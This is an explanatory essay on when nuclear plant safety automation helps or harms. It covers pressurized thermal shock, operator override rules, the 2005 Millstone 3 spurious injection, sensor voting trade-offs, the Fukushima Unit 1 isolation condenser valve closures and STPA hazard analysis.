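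The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), sent to owners of Westinghouse plants on 14 April, says operators should not override a safety system "unless continued operation of engineered safety features will result in unsafe plant conditions". Its example is injection that threatens the reactor vessel, which operators should stop. The 50°F margin guards against water that is too hot for its pressure, which boils and may let the core dry out, but water that is too cold while the pressure is high may crack the vessel. In STPA terms, injection can be unsafe both when it stops too soon and when it continues too long.

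### Pressurized thermal shock

Injection pumps draw cold water from a storage tank and send it towards a steel vessel at nearly 300°C. The vessel's inner surface cools first, but the hotter steel behind it keeps it from shrinking freely, which puts the surface in tension. The stress is roughly EαΔT/(1 − ν), where E is the stiffness of the steel, α its expansion per degree, ν its Poisson's ratio (about 0.3), and ΔT how much colder the surface is than the average of the wall. A difference of 100°C produces about 340 megapascals. In a typical vessel, with a radius about ten times its wall thickness, normal operating pressure adds roughly 155 megapascals.

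New steel can tolerate this. But over decades, neutrons from the core make the steel brittle at higher temperatures than before, and a small crack left from manufacture may then start to grow. Cooling alone often drives a crack only partway through, since the deeper steel is warmer, tougher and under less tension, but high pressure can push it the rest of the way. Engineers call this combination pressurized thermal shock. It is especially serious because a plant has spare pumps but only one vessel, and a large split could drain the vessel faster than the pumps could refill it.

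Part of this pattern appeared at Three Mile Island. After the main coolant pumps stopped, the injected water lowered the temperature in the pipes returning water to the vessel to 150°F. The operators then closed off the leak, and by three hours into the accident the pressure was back up to 2,150 psi. The unit had started up only about a year earlier, so its steel had had little time to become brittle.

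To estimate this risk, the NRC later joined three calculations:

1. Event trees list the sequences that could cool the vessel quickly, such as a broken pipe or a stuck valve, and estimate how often each would occur.
2. A computer model of the plant's water and steam calculates, for each sequence, the temperature and pressure at the vessel wall from minute to minute.
3. A fracture model applies that history to many simulated vessels with different cracks and steel properties, and counts how often a crack goes all the way through the wall.

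The analyst multiplies the frequency of each sequence by the chance that it cracks through the vessel wall, then adds the results. A pipe break that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so adds one failure per ten million reactor-years to the total.

In the 2000s, the NRC applied this approach to three reactors, Oconee 1, Beaver Valley 1 and Palisades, and estimated fewer than one such failure per million reactor-years. Relief valves that stick open and later close were among the important contributors, because the pressure recovers while the vessel is still cold. Identifying this required both the event trees and the fracture model. The danger depends on the order in which the vessel cools and the pressure rises, so the water model has to pass the full history of temperature and pressure to the fracture model, not just the lowest temperature and the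 highest pressure.

Each part of the method has a weakness. The event trees include only sequences that somebody thought of. The water model has to predict how well cold injected water mixes with hot water before it reaches the wall, which is difficult when the coolant pumps are off. The fracture model uses statistical estimates for cracks too small for inspectors to find. The results also depend on the analyst's estimate of how often operators would reduce injection in time.

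### When should people be able to stop an automatic action?

The accident is a strong argument for leaving automation alone, at least at first. The operators at Three Mile Island made their most damaging change less than five minutes into the accident. International guidelines for nuclear plants require automatic safety systems to handle foreseen events without help in the short term, usually for 30 minutes, during which operators can watch and think without having to act.

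Lackman (2011) argues for human intervention in *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*, a report for Sweden's radiation safety authority that describes three occasions when people rescued a situation that automation could not handle.

At Vandellós in Spain in 1989, a turbine fire melted the compressed-air lines that worked most of the plant's valves. Operators kept the reactor cool partly by turning valves with handwheels. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant kept two of the four emergency diesel generators from starting automatically. Operators connected them by hand after 22 minutes. A later analysis found that a core melt would have been very likely if all four power trains had failed and nobody had acted for eight hours.

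The third case, in Switzerland in 1996, involved two reactors at the same plant. One had shut down and was drawing its electricity from the other. Managers decided to restart it with the automatic sequence. An operator in the control room who was not taking part in the restart realised that the sequence would briefly disconnect the reactor from its only source of power at the time, and stopped it. If the power had been cut, backup diesels would probably have stabilised the plant. Lackman suggests that being an onlooker made it easier for this operator to question the plan.

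These cases support giving operators manual controls more strongly than they support letting operators override automation. At Vandellós and Forsmark, people took an action that the automation had failed to take. Only the Swiss operator stopped an automatic sequence, which was a restart rather than a safety action. Lackman looked for illustrative examples, partly by asking people who worked in training, so the three cases cannot show how often intervention helps. Lackman accepts that operators should probably be unable to interfere with some safety systems.

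Human action had mixed effects at Three Mile Island too. Operators restored the emergency feedwater and eventually stopped the leak. They also kept the main coolant pumps running for over an hour, although conditions no longer met the plant's requirements for protecting the pumps from damage. Rogovin and Frampton believe the core could have suffered worse damage if the operators had followed those requirements and shut the pumps off, since even a froth of steam and water carried heat away.

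A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose that every million reactor-years include 1,000 leaks that need injection and 1,000 stuck valves that later close. In the stuck-valve cases, continued injection cracks the vessel once in 1,000 times, and operators who are allowed to reduce it prevent nine out of ten of these failures. In the leak cases, wrongly stopping injection destroys the core. Operators make this mistake in one leak in 100 if they may stop injection whenever they judge best, but in one in 10,000 if they must first check measured conditions.

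| Rule | Vessel failures | Cores lost to a wrong stop | Total per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop at the operator's discretion | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Stop only under measured conditions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On these numbers, discretion beats a complete ban only if operators wrongly stop fewer than about one in 1,100 needed injections. That is a hard standard to meet for people who mostly see needless ones. The example overstates the harm of a wrong stop, which need not destroy the core if someone notices in time, and at Three Mile Island there was more than an hour to do so. But the figure for measured conditions may be too optimistic, since the operators at Robinson decided whether the injection was real without first consulting the conditions.

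Designers can build the conditions into the equipment instead. At a Swedish plant that Lackman visited, operators can intervene in the automatic closing of the reactor's isolation valves only if certain instruments show the right values. An interlock like this prevents hasty decisions, but its designers must foresee every situation in which stopping the automatic action would be safer. For instance, an interlock that let operators stop injection only when the water was well below boiling would have been right for the leak at Three Mile Island. But if a faulty temperature sensor made cold water appear hot, the same interlock could keep operators from stopping injection while the vessel was at risk of cracking.

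## The risk of a safety action nobody needed: Millstone 3, 2005

On 17 April 2005, emergency injection started at Unit 3 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, although the reactor was running normally and had lost no water. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the reactor needed emergency injection and the operators cut it back. At 8:29 a.m., with the Millstone unit at full power, its protection system wrongly registered low pressure in a steam line, which can mean that the pipe has broken. The system shut the reactor down, closed the main steam isolation valves and started one of the two trains of emergency cooling.

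The false signal came from a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows out of tin plating and conducts electricity. According to the NRC's *Issue 200*, a whisker had grown between two components on a logic card in the protection system and shorted the card to ground. *Reactor Shutdown* (Daddona, 2005) reports that the technicians suspected a computer fault but were stumped for the first 24 hours. A whisker can also burn away after causing a short circuit, which removes the evidence. This happened in a neutron detector at Dresden in 1987, and the detector went back to working normally.

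### An hour of needless injection

The NRC's *Millstone 3 Inadvertent Reactor Trip and Safety Injection* (2006) describes what happened next. The control rods went in, and three auxiliary feedwater pumps started supplying water to the steam generators. The steam-driven pump tripped about eight seconds after it began delivering water, and the crew did not restart it until 10:19. The two electric pumps ran throughout. Meanwhile, injection was adding water to a full reactor. At 8:40 the pressure reached 2,350 psi, and both relief valves on the pressurizer began opening and closing as designed. The crew stopped injection at 9:13.

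Bob Meyer describes the crew's actions in a short article that the NRC filed with an email from a newspaper reporter, Williams (2005). The emergency procedure required operators to manually start any injection equipment that had failed to start automatically, so they started the second train. This would have been right in a real emergency, but here it meant that both trains were injecting when neither was needed.

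The half-complete signal had also closed off the relief valves on two of the four steam generators, so those two had to release steam through their safety valves. An indicator then kept showing a safety valve as open, as if steam were escaping through a valve that nobody could shut. The operators checked other instruments, recognised that the indication was false and did not start the procedure for a steam leak. Meyer credits recent training for this.

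The pressurizer filled completely and the relief valves discharged water. A pressure surge also blew the packing out of two valves on the injection line. About 1,000 gallons leaked into the auxiliary building and contaminated about 2,000 square feet on each of two floors.

### The event tree

The NRC runs a programme that estimates how close real events came to damaging a reactor core. It calculates the conditional core damage probability, the chance that further failures would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. For Millstone, the analysts drew an event tree with one question, whether the operators would stop the injection.

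| Do the operators stop injection? | Chance | Event the analysts assumed | Chance of core damage in that event | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.998 | A shutdown without the steam-driven pump | 5.4 in a million | 5.4 in a million |
| No | 0.002 | A small leak through a stuck-open valve | 1,100 in a million | 2.2 in a million |
| Total | 1 | | | 7.6 in a million |

The analysts treated the pump's failure as certain because it had happened. The operators' success had also happened, but the analysts gave it a probability of 0.998 because the calculation is meant to show what might have followed from the same start.

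The total risk is about 7.6 in a million, or one chance in 130,000. The branch in which the operators fail is very unlikely, but it contributes 29% of the risk because a small leak is about 200 times as dangerous as a shutdown. An ordinary shutdown with every pump available carries a risk of 1.9 in a million. The loss of the steam-driven pump added 3.5 in a million, and the possibility that injection would continue until a valve stuck open added 2.2.

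The result depends heavily on estimates of human error. If operators failed to stop injection once in 100 times instead of once in 500, the total would be 16 in a million, which the NRC gives as its upper bound. After a leak, operators also eventually have to switch the pumps from the storage tank to water collected in the containment sump. The NRC's standard model assumed that they would fail to do so 5 times in 1,000, but the analysts used the plant owner's figure of 1.1 in 10,000 because the crew would have a long time to act and the switch was partly automatic. With the standard figure, the total is 18 in a million, already above the stated upper bound, and with the higher failure rates for both tasks it is 66 in a million. The reasons for using the lower figure are good, but the stated range is too narrow to show how much the result depends on it.

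Even the main estimate was high enough for the NRC to keep the event in its database of accident precursors. However, the agency stated in *Issue 200* that whiskers had caused no precursor events and gave this as one reason for not pursuing the problem further.

### A minor event must not grow into a worse one

American safety reviews treat needless injection as the start of a possible accident. The NRC's *Inadvertent Operation of ECCS and Chemical and Volume Control System Malfunction* (1996), a draft chapter of the manual for its reviewers, lists it among the "initiating events" that an applicant for a licence must analyse. The applicant must follow the event from the first signal until the plant is stable, starting from unfavourable conditions such as power 2% above full, and must include the worst single equipment failure.

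One criterion in that chapter is that a fairly common incident must not turn into a worse one unless something else fails independently. This non-escalation principle comes from a 1973 American Nuclear Society standard, which sorts plant conditions into four groups: normal operation, faults of moderate frequency, infrequent faults and limiting faults. The more likely a condition is, the less harm it is allowed to do. Needless injection belongs to the second group and a small loss of coolant to the third.

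Jackson (2014), in *Braidwood Station, Units 1 and 2, and Byron Station*, explains how emergency injection could itself cause a leak. Some plants use their charging pumps for emergency injection, and these pumps can work against a pressure of about 2,600 psi, which is enough to force open the relief and safety valves on the pressurizer. Once the pressurizer is full, the valves pass water. If they were built only for steam, they may stick open and continue to leak.

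The NRC's model of Millstone uses a frequency of one small loss of coolant per 2,500 reactor-years. If a hypothetical plant had a needless injection every 20 years and each one left a valve stuck open, such leaks would be 125 times as common as in the model. Protection that was adequate at the model's frequency might then be far too little.

In December 2005 the NRC issued guidance on this problem in Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-29. While reviewing requests to raise reactor power, its staff had found safety analyses that did not show that minor events would stay minor. The NRC's *Anticipated Transients That Could Develop Into More Serious Events* (2015) invited comments on an expanded version of the guidance. In October 2015 the agency also ordered Exelon, which ran the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, to make its analyses comply, although the NRC had approved those analyses in 2001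 and 2004.

Exelon accepted the principle but argued, in its *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016), that the disagreement was over how to show that a safety valve can pass water and close again. In tests in the early 1980s, valves of the same make worked steadily with water at about 635°F. At about 530°F they chattered and were damaged, but they still closed when the pressure fell. Exelon expected water no colder than 590°F and concluded that its valves might leak but would close.

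The NRC staff were not persuaded, partly because a valve would open about 20 times in the 20 minutes before operators stopped the injection, and a single failure to close would cause a leak. This is a strong objection, because if a valve passing water stuck open once in 1,000 openings, 20 openings would give a 2% chance of a leak. The tests could not show whether the real rate was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

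An NRC appeal panel sided with Exelon in 2016. In a draft of its report, the panel agreed that non-escalation was an established standard at these plants, but it found no established rule that a valve must be assumed to stick open because nobody has certified it for water. The panel also cited a risk study which assumed that every overfilled pressurizer led to a leak. Even with that assumption, needless injection accounted for about 1% of the estimated risk of core damage from faults inside the plant, and a perfect remedy would prevent at most 1.5 core melts in ten million reactor-years.

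The NRC withdrew the guidance in June 2019. According to its *Withdrawal of Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-29 and its Draft Revision 1* (2019), some of the positions in the guidance needed clarification, some no longer had support, and some amounted to new agency policy. The detailed reasons are mostly secret. In *Braidwood & Byron*, Miranda (2019) says that when he obtained the internal memorandum behind the decision, 18 of its 19 staff positions were blacked out. Miranda, a retired NRC engineer, had a stake in the decision because he had written both the guidance and the order to Exelon. In a letter refusing to release the rest of the memorandum, the NRC (2019) called the withdrawal an interim step and said it expected to put new positions into its review manual. The NRC did not reject the non-escalation principle itself in any of its public reasons.

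Plants can avoid the argument by fitting relief valves that can handle water. Miranda's *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081* (2020) lists five reactors whose owners had made this upgrade, including Millstone 3 in 1998. When Millstone 3's pressurizer filled in 2005, the valves passed water and then closed. They leaked about 5 gallons a minute afterwards, within the limit of 10. This one success doesn't show that ordinary valves would have failed, but relief valves had stuck open before, at Three Mile Island and, according to the NRC's *Issue 70*, at Crystal River 3 in 1980.

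### How many sensors should have to agree?

Designers can also make needless actions rarer by requiring several sensors to agree before the action starts, but this raises the chance of failure on demand. A few assumptions about the sensors are enough to calculate the size of this trade-off.

Suppose a sensor fails dangerously at a rate λ of one per million hours. A dangerous failure leaves it unable to signal a real emergency, and nobody notices until the next yearly test (the interval between tests is T = 8,760 hours). The sensor also gives false alarms at a rate σ of ten per million hours. Staff notice these at once and repair the sensor within 24 hours.

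With one sensor, the chance that it has failed unnoticed by time t after a test is about λt. This rises from zero to λT, so its average is λT/2, or one in 228. False alarms start the action at the rate σ, about once in 11 years.

In a **one-out-of-two** arrangement, either sensor can start the action, so it fails on demand only if both have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year, or one in 39,000. Squaring the single-sensor average would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both sensors are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test. A false alarm from either sensor also starts the action, so the rate of spurious actuations doubles to 2σ, or one every 5.7 years.

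With **two-out-of-three** voting, the action fails on demand if any two of the three sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the chance is 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)², or one in 13,000. A single false alarm now only brings a technician. A spurious actuation requires a first false alarm, at a rate of 3σ, and then a second from either of the other sensors during the 24-hour repair. The rate is 3σ × 2σ × 24, or once in about 7,900 years.

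Compared with one out of two, this arrangement is three times as likely to fail on demand but produces about 1,400 times fewer spurious actuations. The calculation assumes that sensors fail independently, so the trade-off may be less favorable than these figures suggest.

### Faults that reach every sensor at once

A technician may calibrate all three sensors wrongly, or water may reach all of them, as it reached the panels in the 1991 fire-system accident. The NRC's Millstone analysis includes this kind of shared failure for the two electric feedwater pumps. Each pump fails to start 1.5 times in 1,000, so if the pumps were independent, both would fail about 2.25 times in a million. The analysts put the chance of both failing from a common cause at 99 in a million, 44 times as high. That common-cause failure, followed by the operators' failure to cool the core another way, accounts for over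 a third of the risk in the branch where they stop injection.

A simple correction assumes that a fixed share, β, of sensor failures affects every sensor at once. For the two pumps this share is between 6 and 7%. The table uses 5% for both dangerous sensor failures and false alarms. Failures shared by all sensors add βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand, however many sensors there are, and βσ to the rate of spurious actuations.

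| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 5% common | Spurious actuation, independent | Spurious actuation, 5% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | Every 11 years | Every 11 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 4,100 | Every 5.7 years | Every 5.9 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3,500 | Every 7,900 years | Every 220 years |

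Common causes now account for most of the failures on demand in both voting arrangements, and for nearly all the spurious actuations with two-out-of-three voting. A fourth identical sensor would help little, but sensors of different makes, or sensors that measure different quantities, would help more because they lower β.

Software can also be a common cause of failure. The NRC's 1996 draft mentions a reactor design in which a steam pressure regulator could fail in a certain way only if three independent channels failed together. Reviewers classed this as a software failure common to all three channels. They did not expect it to happen in the plant's lifetime and applied a looser limit to its consequences.

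Sensor voting would not have prevented the Millstone event, because the fault was in the logic that acts on the sensors' signals. If a logic card gave a false signal only once in a million hours, it would start the action once in 114 years, about twice as often as the three sensors would. Westinghouse (2005), which made the protection system, warned owners that a whisker could in principle also block a real shutdown signal, though it considered this highly unlikely.

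### When an action is not worth automating

These rates matter only in combination with the harm that each outcome does. One way to combine them is:

Net benefit per year = D(1 − p)A − D(1 − p)H − SF

D is the number of real demands per year, and p is the chance of failure on demand. Each time the action works, it averts harm A and its side effects do harm H. S is the number of spurious actuations per year, and each one does harm F. A is relative to what would happen without the automation, so it is small if operators would usually do the job by hand.

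If H is larger than A, the action does more harm than good whenever it operates as designed, as the Chernobyl shutdown did when few control rods were in the core. Better sensors would not help in that case, because they would only trigger the harmful action more reliably.

Suppose a designer considers adding an automatic signal that would start injection after some fault. Harm is the chance of a core melt. Based on the NRC's Millstone figures, that chance is about 4 in a million for a needless shutdown with injection when all the feedwater pumps work, so F = 0.000004. The other two values are invented. Without the signal, operators would fail to prevent a core melt in one case in 100, so A = 0.01. On a real demand, side effects cause a core melt in one case in 1,000, so H = 0.001. The table gives core melts prevented minus core melts caused per billion reactor-years, using the sensor figures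 that include common causes.

| How often the fault occurs | One sensor | One out of two | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 2,500 years | +3,230 | +2,920 | +3,580 |
| Once in 100,000 years | −260 | −590 | +70 |
| Once in a million years | −340 | −670 | −9 |

For the most frequent fault, which is about as common as a small loss of coolant in the NRC's model, the signal is worth having with any arrangement. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 years, it is worth having only with two-out-of-three voting. For the rarest fault, it does net harm with every arrangement, so the designer should leave the action to the operators.

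One out of two comes last in every row, although it is the least likely to fail on demand. Even a single sensor works more than 99% of the time, so a second one adds little benefit and doubles the false starts. This would change if operators had no time to act, because each missed demand would then lead to a core melt. With A − H close to 1 and a fault every 2,500 years, two sensors would prevent about 1,300 more core melts per billion reactor-years than one.

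D is usually the least certain number in such a calculation. A plant can count its spurious actuations within a few decades, but nobody can observe whether a fault occurs once in 100,000 years or once in a million. With two-out-of-three voting, the result changes sign when the fault occurs about once in 500,000 years. The formula also treats A as fixed, although operators who have seen many needless injections may stop a necessary one too soon, which would lower A for every signal that starts the same pumps.

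## Valves that close by themselves: Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 and a hazard analysis of steam isolation

At Millstone, a short circuit produced a false sign of a broken steam pipe. On 11 March 2011, just after a tsunami disabled most of the equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a loss of battery power almost certainly produced the same false sign at Unit 1. The false signal triggered a command to close valves on the isolation condenser, the only cooling system at Unit 1 that needed no pump.

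An isolation condenser is a set of tubes in a large tank of water. Steam from the reactor enters the tubes, condenses and flows back to the reactor by natural circulation. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling according to the American Nuclear Society, or six according to Unit 1's procedures. Unit 1 had two condensers, A and B, each with four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment and two outside. Operators left three valves open on each condenser and started or stopped it with the fourth, valve 3, on the return pipe outside the containment.

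The Japanese government's investigation committee reconstructed the afternoon in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its 2011 interim report (TEPCO owned the plant). At 14:46 an earthquake cut off outside power. The reactor protection system lost its supply, which automatically closed the main steam isolation valves between the reactor and the turbine. Pressure in the reactor rose, and at 14:52 both condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the crew expected to exceed a limit of 55°C per hour and stopped both at 15:03. The crew then used only condenser A, opening and closing valve 3A three times to hold the pressure steady. The largest wave reached the plant at about 15:36. Unit 1 lost alternating current (AC) a minute later and direct current (DC) from its batteries over roughly the next quarter of an hour.

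### A power failure that registered as a broken pipe

Each condenser had a detector for broken pipes. Steam going round a bend presses harder on the outside than on the inside, and the difference grows with the flow. A broken pipe would make the flow very high. When the pressure difference passed a set limit, the detector's circuit opened and its current stopped. A relay then released and switched on the motors that closed all four valves.

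Designers often build detectors this way so that a cut wire or a flat battery starts the protective action instead of disabling it. But the circuit then gives the same signal for a broken pipe and for lost power. At Unit 1 the signal also locked in, so high reactor pressure could not start the condenser, as it normally would, until someone in the control room pressed a reset button.

The valves did not all respond alike, partly because they had different power supplies.

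| Valve | Position | Motor supply | Just before the tsunami | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Outside the containment | DC | Open | Closed at 18:18, then reopened by the crew |
| 3A | Outside | DC | Probably closed by the crew | Closed at 18:18, then reopened by the crew |
| 1A and 4A | Inside | AC | Open | Partly open, by an unknown amount |
| 2B | Outside | DC | Open | Closed |

Valve 2B is the best evidence that the automatic closure happened, because inspectors found it shut in October 2011 although nobody had commanded it to close. Valve 2A is also evidence of the automatic closure.

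The inner valves are harder to explain. They needed 20 to 30 seconds of AC power to close, and the signal to close came only when the detector lost DC power. They would have stayed open if the AC supply had failed first, and closed completely if the detector had failed well before it. The committee suggested that AC power failed while the valves were moving. Modern Power Systems reported that TEPCO also concluded they had not shut fully, because condenser A's tank had lost some water. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. The IAEA noted in a 2015 technical volume that nobody had yet confirmed the inner valves' positions.

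The sources also differ over what stopped the cooling. The IAEA attributes it to the crew, who had closed valve 3A just before the wave arrived. The committee agreed that 3A was probably closed, because reactor pressure had started to rise just before the power failed. But it also held that the automatic signal had wholly or partly closed the other valves. Both can be true, since one closed valve is enough to stop the flow. Condenser A had run for about 11 of the previous 20 minutes, so 3A could almost as easily have been open when the wave arrived. If it had been open, the automatic signal would probably have shut the condenser down anyway.

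The automatic closure mattered more for recovery. The motors had no power, and the crew could reach the inner valves by hand only by entering the containment. When some battery power returned in the evening, they could open the outer valves but not the inner ones.

### What the crew and the emergency centre believed

The condenser's indicator lamps went dark when the power failed, and nobody could remember whether valve 3A was open. At first, none of the crew thought of the automatic closure. Nobody on the shift had ever seen the condenser run. Senior colleagues had told some of them that a working condenser blew steam with a roar from two vents in the reactor building's wall, nicknamed the "swine's snout", but nobody went to look at the vents.

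At 16:42 a water-level gauge started working again and showed the level falling. The crew began to suspect the condenser and prepared a fire pump as an alternative. By 17:15 engineers at the site's emergency centre had calculated that the top of the fuel would be uncovered in about an hour, but nobody there connected this with the condenser. At 17:50 crew members on their way to check the tank turned back at the door of the reactor building because the radiation exceeded the maximum their meter could read. The committee thinks it highly possible that the core was already becoming uncovered.

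At 18:18 the lamps for valves 2A and 3A lit up and showed both closed. Valve 2A should have been open, so the crew worked out that the automatic closure had operated. They opened both valves and saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank was short of water and that uncooled steam might burst the pipes, so they closed 3A again at 18:25. They reopened 3A at 21:30, after finding in the procedures that the tank would last for hours without refilling. They heard steam only briefly.

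The emergency centre learned that the crew had opened the valves at 18:18, but not that they had closed one of them seven minutes later. Its staff still believed that the condenser was cooling Unit 1 and worried more about Unit 2. According to the IAEA, water from a fire engine first reached the Unit 1 reactor at about 04:00 the next morning. Condenser A's tank was still 65% full in October, compared with the normal 80%, so the condenser could have done very little cooling after the tsunami.

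The committee judged that the crew's decision to close 3A at 18:25 had almost no effect on the reactor. The emergency centre's wrong process model probably did more harm, because it delayed preparations to get water into the reactor another way. It would have cost almost nothing to post a warning on the control panel that a loss of battery power closes these valves.

### Two conflicting safe states

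The condenser's pipes carry reactor steam out of the containment. If one breaks outside, the reactor loses water as steam escapes into the building until somebody shuts a valve. Closing the valves stops the leak and does little harm as long as the reactor has other means of cooling. In a blackout, the pipe is intact, the other cooling systems are failing, and the condenser is the system the reactor most needs, so the safe position is open. A book chapter on the accident, *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in the situation that arose.

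The designers had to choose what the valves should do when the detector gave no information. The choice usually makes no difference, because the pipe is intact and other cooling works. As an invented example, suppose that one detector power failure in 100 comes from something that also disables all other cooling, and that one in 100,000 happens when the pipe is already broken. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, closing the valves does 1,000 times as much harm on average as leaving them open.

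The best argument for closing is that a pipe break might cut the detector's power, for instance if a jet of steam hit the cables. If breaks caused more than one in 100 power failures, closing would be the better choice on these numbers. A designer therefore needs to know how often each cause of power loss coincides with a broken pipe, and how often it coincides with a loss of other cooling. For example, a flood that reaches the batteries will probably reach much other equipment too.

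Keeping every valve in its existing position would not have solved the problem, because valve 3A was probably closed. Requiring a powered signal to close the valves would also have a drawback, because a detector without power would miss a real pipe break. To keep the condenser running through a blackout, the designers would have needed valves that opened on a loss of power, or a way for the crew to open all four by hand from outside the containment.

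### Losses, hazards and controllers

STPA is meant to reveal conflicts like this before a plant is built. John Thomas applied it to an automatic main steam isolation valve in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). He analysed a generalised version of the EPR, a modern reactor with digital controls. Like the reactor at Three Mile Island, it has steam generators, and the valve is on the pipe that carries steam from one of them to the turbine.

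Closing the valve limits the damage from three faults: a ruptured tube inside the steam generator, which can let radioactive water into the steam, a leak in the steam pipe, and a leak in the pipe that feeds water to the generator. But a closed valve also keeps that steam generator from cooling the reactor normally, so other systems have to take over.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as deaths, contamination of the environment, damaged equipment and lost electricity. Next come the hazards. Thomas used four:

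- release of radioactive material
- a reactor temperature that is too high
- equipment operating beyond its limits
- a reactor shutdown.

An analyst who lists a shutdown as a hazard has to count a needless valve closure as unsafe, even though engineers usually think of a shutdown as the safe outcome.

The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back. Four controllers can order this valve to close: the operator, the main protection system, a backup automatic system of a different design, and a controller for non-safety functions that can pass on the operator's command. All orders go to a priority module, which uses a preset ranking to decide which one reaches the valve's motor. A sensor measures the torque on the valve to detect whether it has closed, and sends its reading to the priority module. Other sensors send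 pressures and water levels to the controllers.

### Finding the unsafe control actions

For the third step, Thomas identified four facts a controller must know to decide correctly: whether a tube had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam pipe was leaking, and whether other systems could supply enough cooling. Each has two possible values, which gives 2⁴ = 16 contexts. For each context, Thomas judged whether it would be hazardous to close the valve, not to close it, to close it too late, or to close it too early, which makes 64 judgements. The fourth type of unsafe action, stopping too soon or continuing too long, did not apply to this command.

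The table below combines contexts with similar results.

| Fault | Other cooling | Closing | Not closing | Closing late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adequate | Hazardous: needless shutdown | Safe | Hazardous: needless shutdown |
| Steam or feedwater leak, no tube rupture | Adequate | Safe | Hazardous: overheating, damage | Hazardous |
| Tube rupture, with or without a leak | Adequate | Safe, if pressure has come down first | Hazardous: all four hazards | Hazardous |
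| None | Inadequate | Hazardous: overheating, shutdown | Safe | Hazardous |
| Tube rupture only | Inadequate | Hazardous | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Steam or feedwater leak, with or without a tube rupture | Inadequate | Hazardous | Hazardous | Hazardous |

Timing matters most after a tube rupture. If the valve closes late, radioactive water has already reached the turbine side of the plant. If it closes while pressure in the steam generator is still high, the pressure rises further and may damage equipment or open a relief valve. The controller therefore has to let the pressure fall before closing the valve, but it can't wait long.

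The analyst turns each unsafe action into a requirement by reversing it. Not closing the valve after a tube rupture is hazardous, so the controller must close it after a rupture. Closing the valve when other cooling is inadequate is also hazardous, so the controller must not close it under that condition. Each requirement looks reasonable alone, but no controller can meet both when a tube ruptures and other cooling is inadequate. If P is the set of contexts in which closing is hazardous and N is the set in which not closing is hazardous, the conflicts are P ∩ N. Here that set contains seven of the 16 contexts, and a computer can find them.

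It is usually best to resolve a conflict by changing the design so that a safe option exists, for example by making the other cooling systems more reliable. Otherwise somebody has to choose the lesser harm. After talking to nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas assumed that it might be best to keep the valve open after a tube rupture alone, accepting contamination in exchange for cooling. In the other six contexts the steam generator is losing its water or steam, so closing the valve keeps more cooling for a while. Thomas stressed that specialists would have to check both choices.

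Existing controllers took no account of the other cooling systems and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. Thomas reports that earlier safety analyses may never have examined the seven contexts. This finding is useful, but the table gives each context one row however rare it is, so the seven contexts do not necessarily account for seven-sixteenths of the risk. A rupture during a failure of other cooling is far less likely than either event alone.

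### From unsafe actions to causes

In the last step the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Some explain why a controller would give the wrong command, and others explain why the valve would not operate as commanded even when the command is right.

Thomas showed the procedure on an automatic train door. One unsafe action is failing to open the door when the train has stopped and there is an emergency. The controller might wrongly register that the train is still moving, or might not receive the emergency signal. It might also send the right command to a motor that a fire has disabled. This last scenario leads to a requirement that the motor withstand the fire.

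The same method gives scenarios for the steam valve. An operator might close it because gauges show the backup cooling pumps running, although a blocked pipe keeps water from reaching the reactor. The protection system might order it to close because a faulty sensor indicates a leak, while the priority module's ranking blocks the operator's attempt to reopen it. Because the valve's position sensor relies on torque, a valve that jams halfway might register as closed, which would repeat the problem with the relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island.

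For the isolation condenser, an analyst would ask why the valves might close when the pipe was intact and no other cooling was available. Tracing the detector's signal backwards leads to a relay that releases when its power supply fails. This is easy to see after the accident, but the search requires no knowledge of tsunamis. The analyst only has to ask what a controller does when it loses each of its inputs.

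Thomas suggests that a train door controller should assume the train is not at a platform whenever the platform sensor gives no reading, so that the doors don't open in the wrong place. The designers of the condenser's detector reasoned the same way, which shows how easily the problem could recur. A default like this needs its own row in the table, with "no reading" as a value alongside "yes" and "no".

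### What failure modes analysis and fault trees would find

An analyst using FMEA would note that the steam valve can stick open, stick halfway, close slowly or close without a command, that the torque sensor can give a false reading, and that the priority module can pass on the wrong command. The analysis would catch both a needless closure and a failure to close, and it would probably treat individual parts more thoroughly than STPA.

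FMEA is much weaker at analysing closures that happen as designed. When the valve closes correctly after a tube rupture while other cooling is inadequate, no part of the valve system has failed, so the worksheet doesn't list the event. Some regulations reinforce this weakness. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) quotes a Finnish rule directing analysts to focus on one failure at a time. Under that rule, an FMEA of Unit 1's condenser could have listed "detector loses power, valves close" and classed it as a failure in the safe direction.

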